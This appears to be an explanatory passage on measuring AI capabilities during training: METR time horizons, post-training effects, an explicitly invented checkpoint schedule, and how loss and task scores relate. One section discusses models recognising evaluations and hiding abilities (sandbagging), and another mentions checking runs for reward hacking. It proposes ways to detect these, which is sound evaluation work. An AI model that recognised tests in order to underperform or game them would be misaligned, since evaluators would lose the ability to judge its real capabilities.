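METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this kind of work with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and the time they take becomes its difficulty. An AI agent then makes six attempts at it. METR fits a curve, which can be written as

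chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets the steepness. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. With a horizon of four hours and b = 1, it would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, and says nothing about how long the agent itself works.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. No developer could have inferred this from a loss curve, partly because much of the gain came from post-training and better agent software.

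The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. Before METR renewed its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly everything in the test (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

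Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

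Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR also asked models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff considered none of the results useful, although the best models had improved in a year from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it. A long time horizon in software is weak evidence of how well a model does work that requires judgement, and a developer who cares about such work needs people to grade it.

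A full METR evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Developers can't repeat it at every checkpoint, so most would need to run a small automatic version during training and the full one near the end.

### Testing again after post-training

Post-training used to change exam results very little. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an average score on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after post-training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a much larger effect. Bansal and colleagues applied it to a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and the share of GSM8K problems the model solved in one attempt rose from about 2% to 18%. The base model's score would have been a poor predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning.

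Single attempts at post-training can mislead too. At checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds failed to improve at all, so a failure at an early checkpoint may only mean that the developer should try again. The order of training also mattered. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, a decline that a tester who reported only pass@1 would miss.

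### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test or hide an ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limits of its analysis, including that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

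Many tests are easy to recognise because they look artificial, and a model can recognise a test without cheating in it. But the possibility of cheating weakens any argument that a model is safe because it failed to do something dangerous.

Pretraining loss is less exposed to this problem, because training pushes against deliberately bad predictions. Unfortunately, a low loss doesn't show that the finished assistant reveals everything it can do. Several checks help:

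- Build tests from real work, so that they contain fewer signs of being tests.
- Compare behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use.
- Compare the assistant's pass@k with the base model's. If the assistant does much worse, find out why.
- Fine-tune a copy on good solutions and see whether its score rises more than practice could explain.

The password experiments support the last check, but the models in them had not been trained to resist fine-tuning. A model that does resist it could still appear less capable than it is.

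### A schedule for an imaginary run

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the C4 constants used to forecast loss. The 30-billion-parameter model described above trains on 30 billion tokens a day. Each time the total number of training tokens quadruples, the developer tests the model on 400 private programming problems.

| Checkpoint | Tokens | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Solved with 1 answer | Solved within 100 answers | 1 answer, after brief fine-tuning |
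|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion | 2.39 | 2.39 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 47 billion | 2.23 | 2.26 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 188 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 750 billion | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | 3 trillion | 2.03 | 2.03 | 4% | 45% | 21% |

The loss at the second checkpoint, 2.26, is a warning because it exceeds the prediction by more than the developer's tolerance of 0.01 nats. According to the formula, the model should have reached that loss after 34 billion tokens instead of 47 billion, so it is as if the model had learned nothing from more than a quarter of the text. The engineers find that a loading program keeps returning to the same files. They correct it, go back to the first checkpoint and repeat the training, which brings the loss to 2.23. The repair takes about 1% of the run. The programming test could not have detected the fault, because the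 model was expected to fail that test even without the fault.

At the third checkpoint, the loss matches the forecast exactly and the ordinary score is still zero. But the score when the model is allowed 100 answers per problem has risen to 6%, and after fine-tuning the model solves a few problems on the first attempt. The developer now expects the ability to appear during this run, and starts writing harder problems and preparing tests for agents.

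Four of the five checkpoints fall within the first 25 days, and the last comes on day 100. A rule based on compute alone would have left the model untested for 75 days while its scores were rising fastest, so the developer adds tests on days 50 and 75.

After reinforcement learning, the model solves 41% of the problems with one answer per problem, and its loss on web text has risen from 2.03 to 2.15. The developer had decided in advance that a score above 30% would require stronger security before release. The base model scored only 4% and the fine-tuned copy 21%, both below that threshold, so a cautious developer would set the warning level for checkpoints well below 30%. The developer now restarts the agent tests, because the base model's results are weak evidence about the new model.

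### When loss and task scores disagree

During a run, loss and task scores can each improve or stall:

| Loss | Task scores | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improve | General progress, or test material in the training data | Use private tasks written after the data was collected; search the data for overlap |
| Improves | Stall | Gains on text unrelated to the task; all-or-nothing scoring; a test that is too hard or too easy; answers in the wrong format | Measure loss on correct answers, sample 100 answers per problem, and fine-tune a copy briefly |
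| Stalls | Improve | Data closer to the task, post-training or better agent software; leaked questions | Reword the questions, and measure loss on text from the task's own field |
| Stalls | Stall | A fault in the data or code; a learning rate that is too high; too little capacity or data | Compare with the forecast, inspect recent training text, and lower the learning rate on a copy |

The two cases where loss and test scores agree need checking as much as the cases where they disagree, although the forecast may have predicted that both would stall. The developer should repeat the measurement before looking for a cause, since a change of one or two points on a 400-problem test could easily be due to chance.

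### Deciding

The developer can continue the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, change the data, stop, or finish the model but not release it. Loss is most useful for deciding whether to continue. In the hypothetical run, training on another 3 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.013 nats and cost as much again as the whole run. Only task tests can show whether that improvement is worth the money, and the developer should decide which scores would change its decision before it sees any results.

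Sometimes the decision depends on a trend rather than on the model just tested. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent. Acting before a model fails a test is sensible when preparation takes months, but it leaves outsiders with even less to check.

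A strong model may also be ready before the precautions around it are. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.
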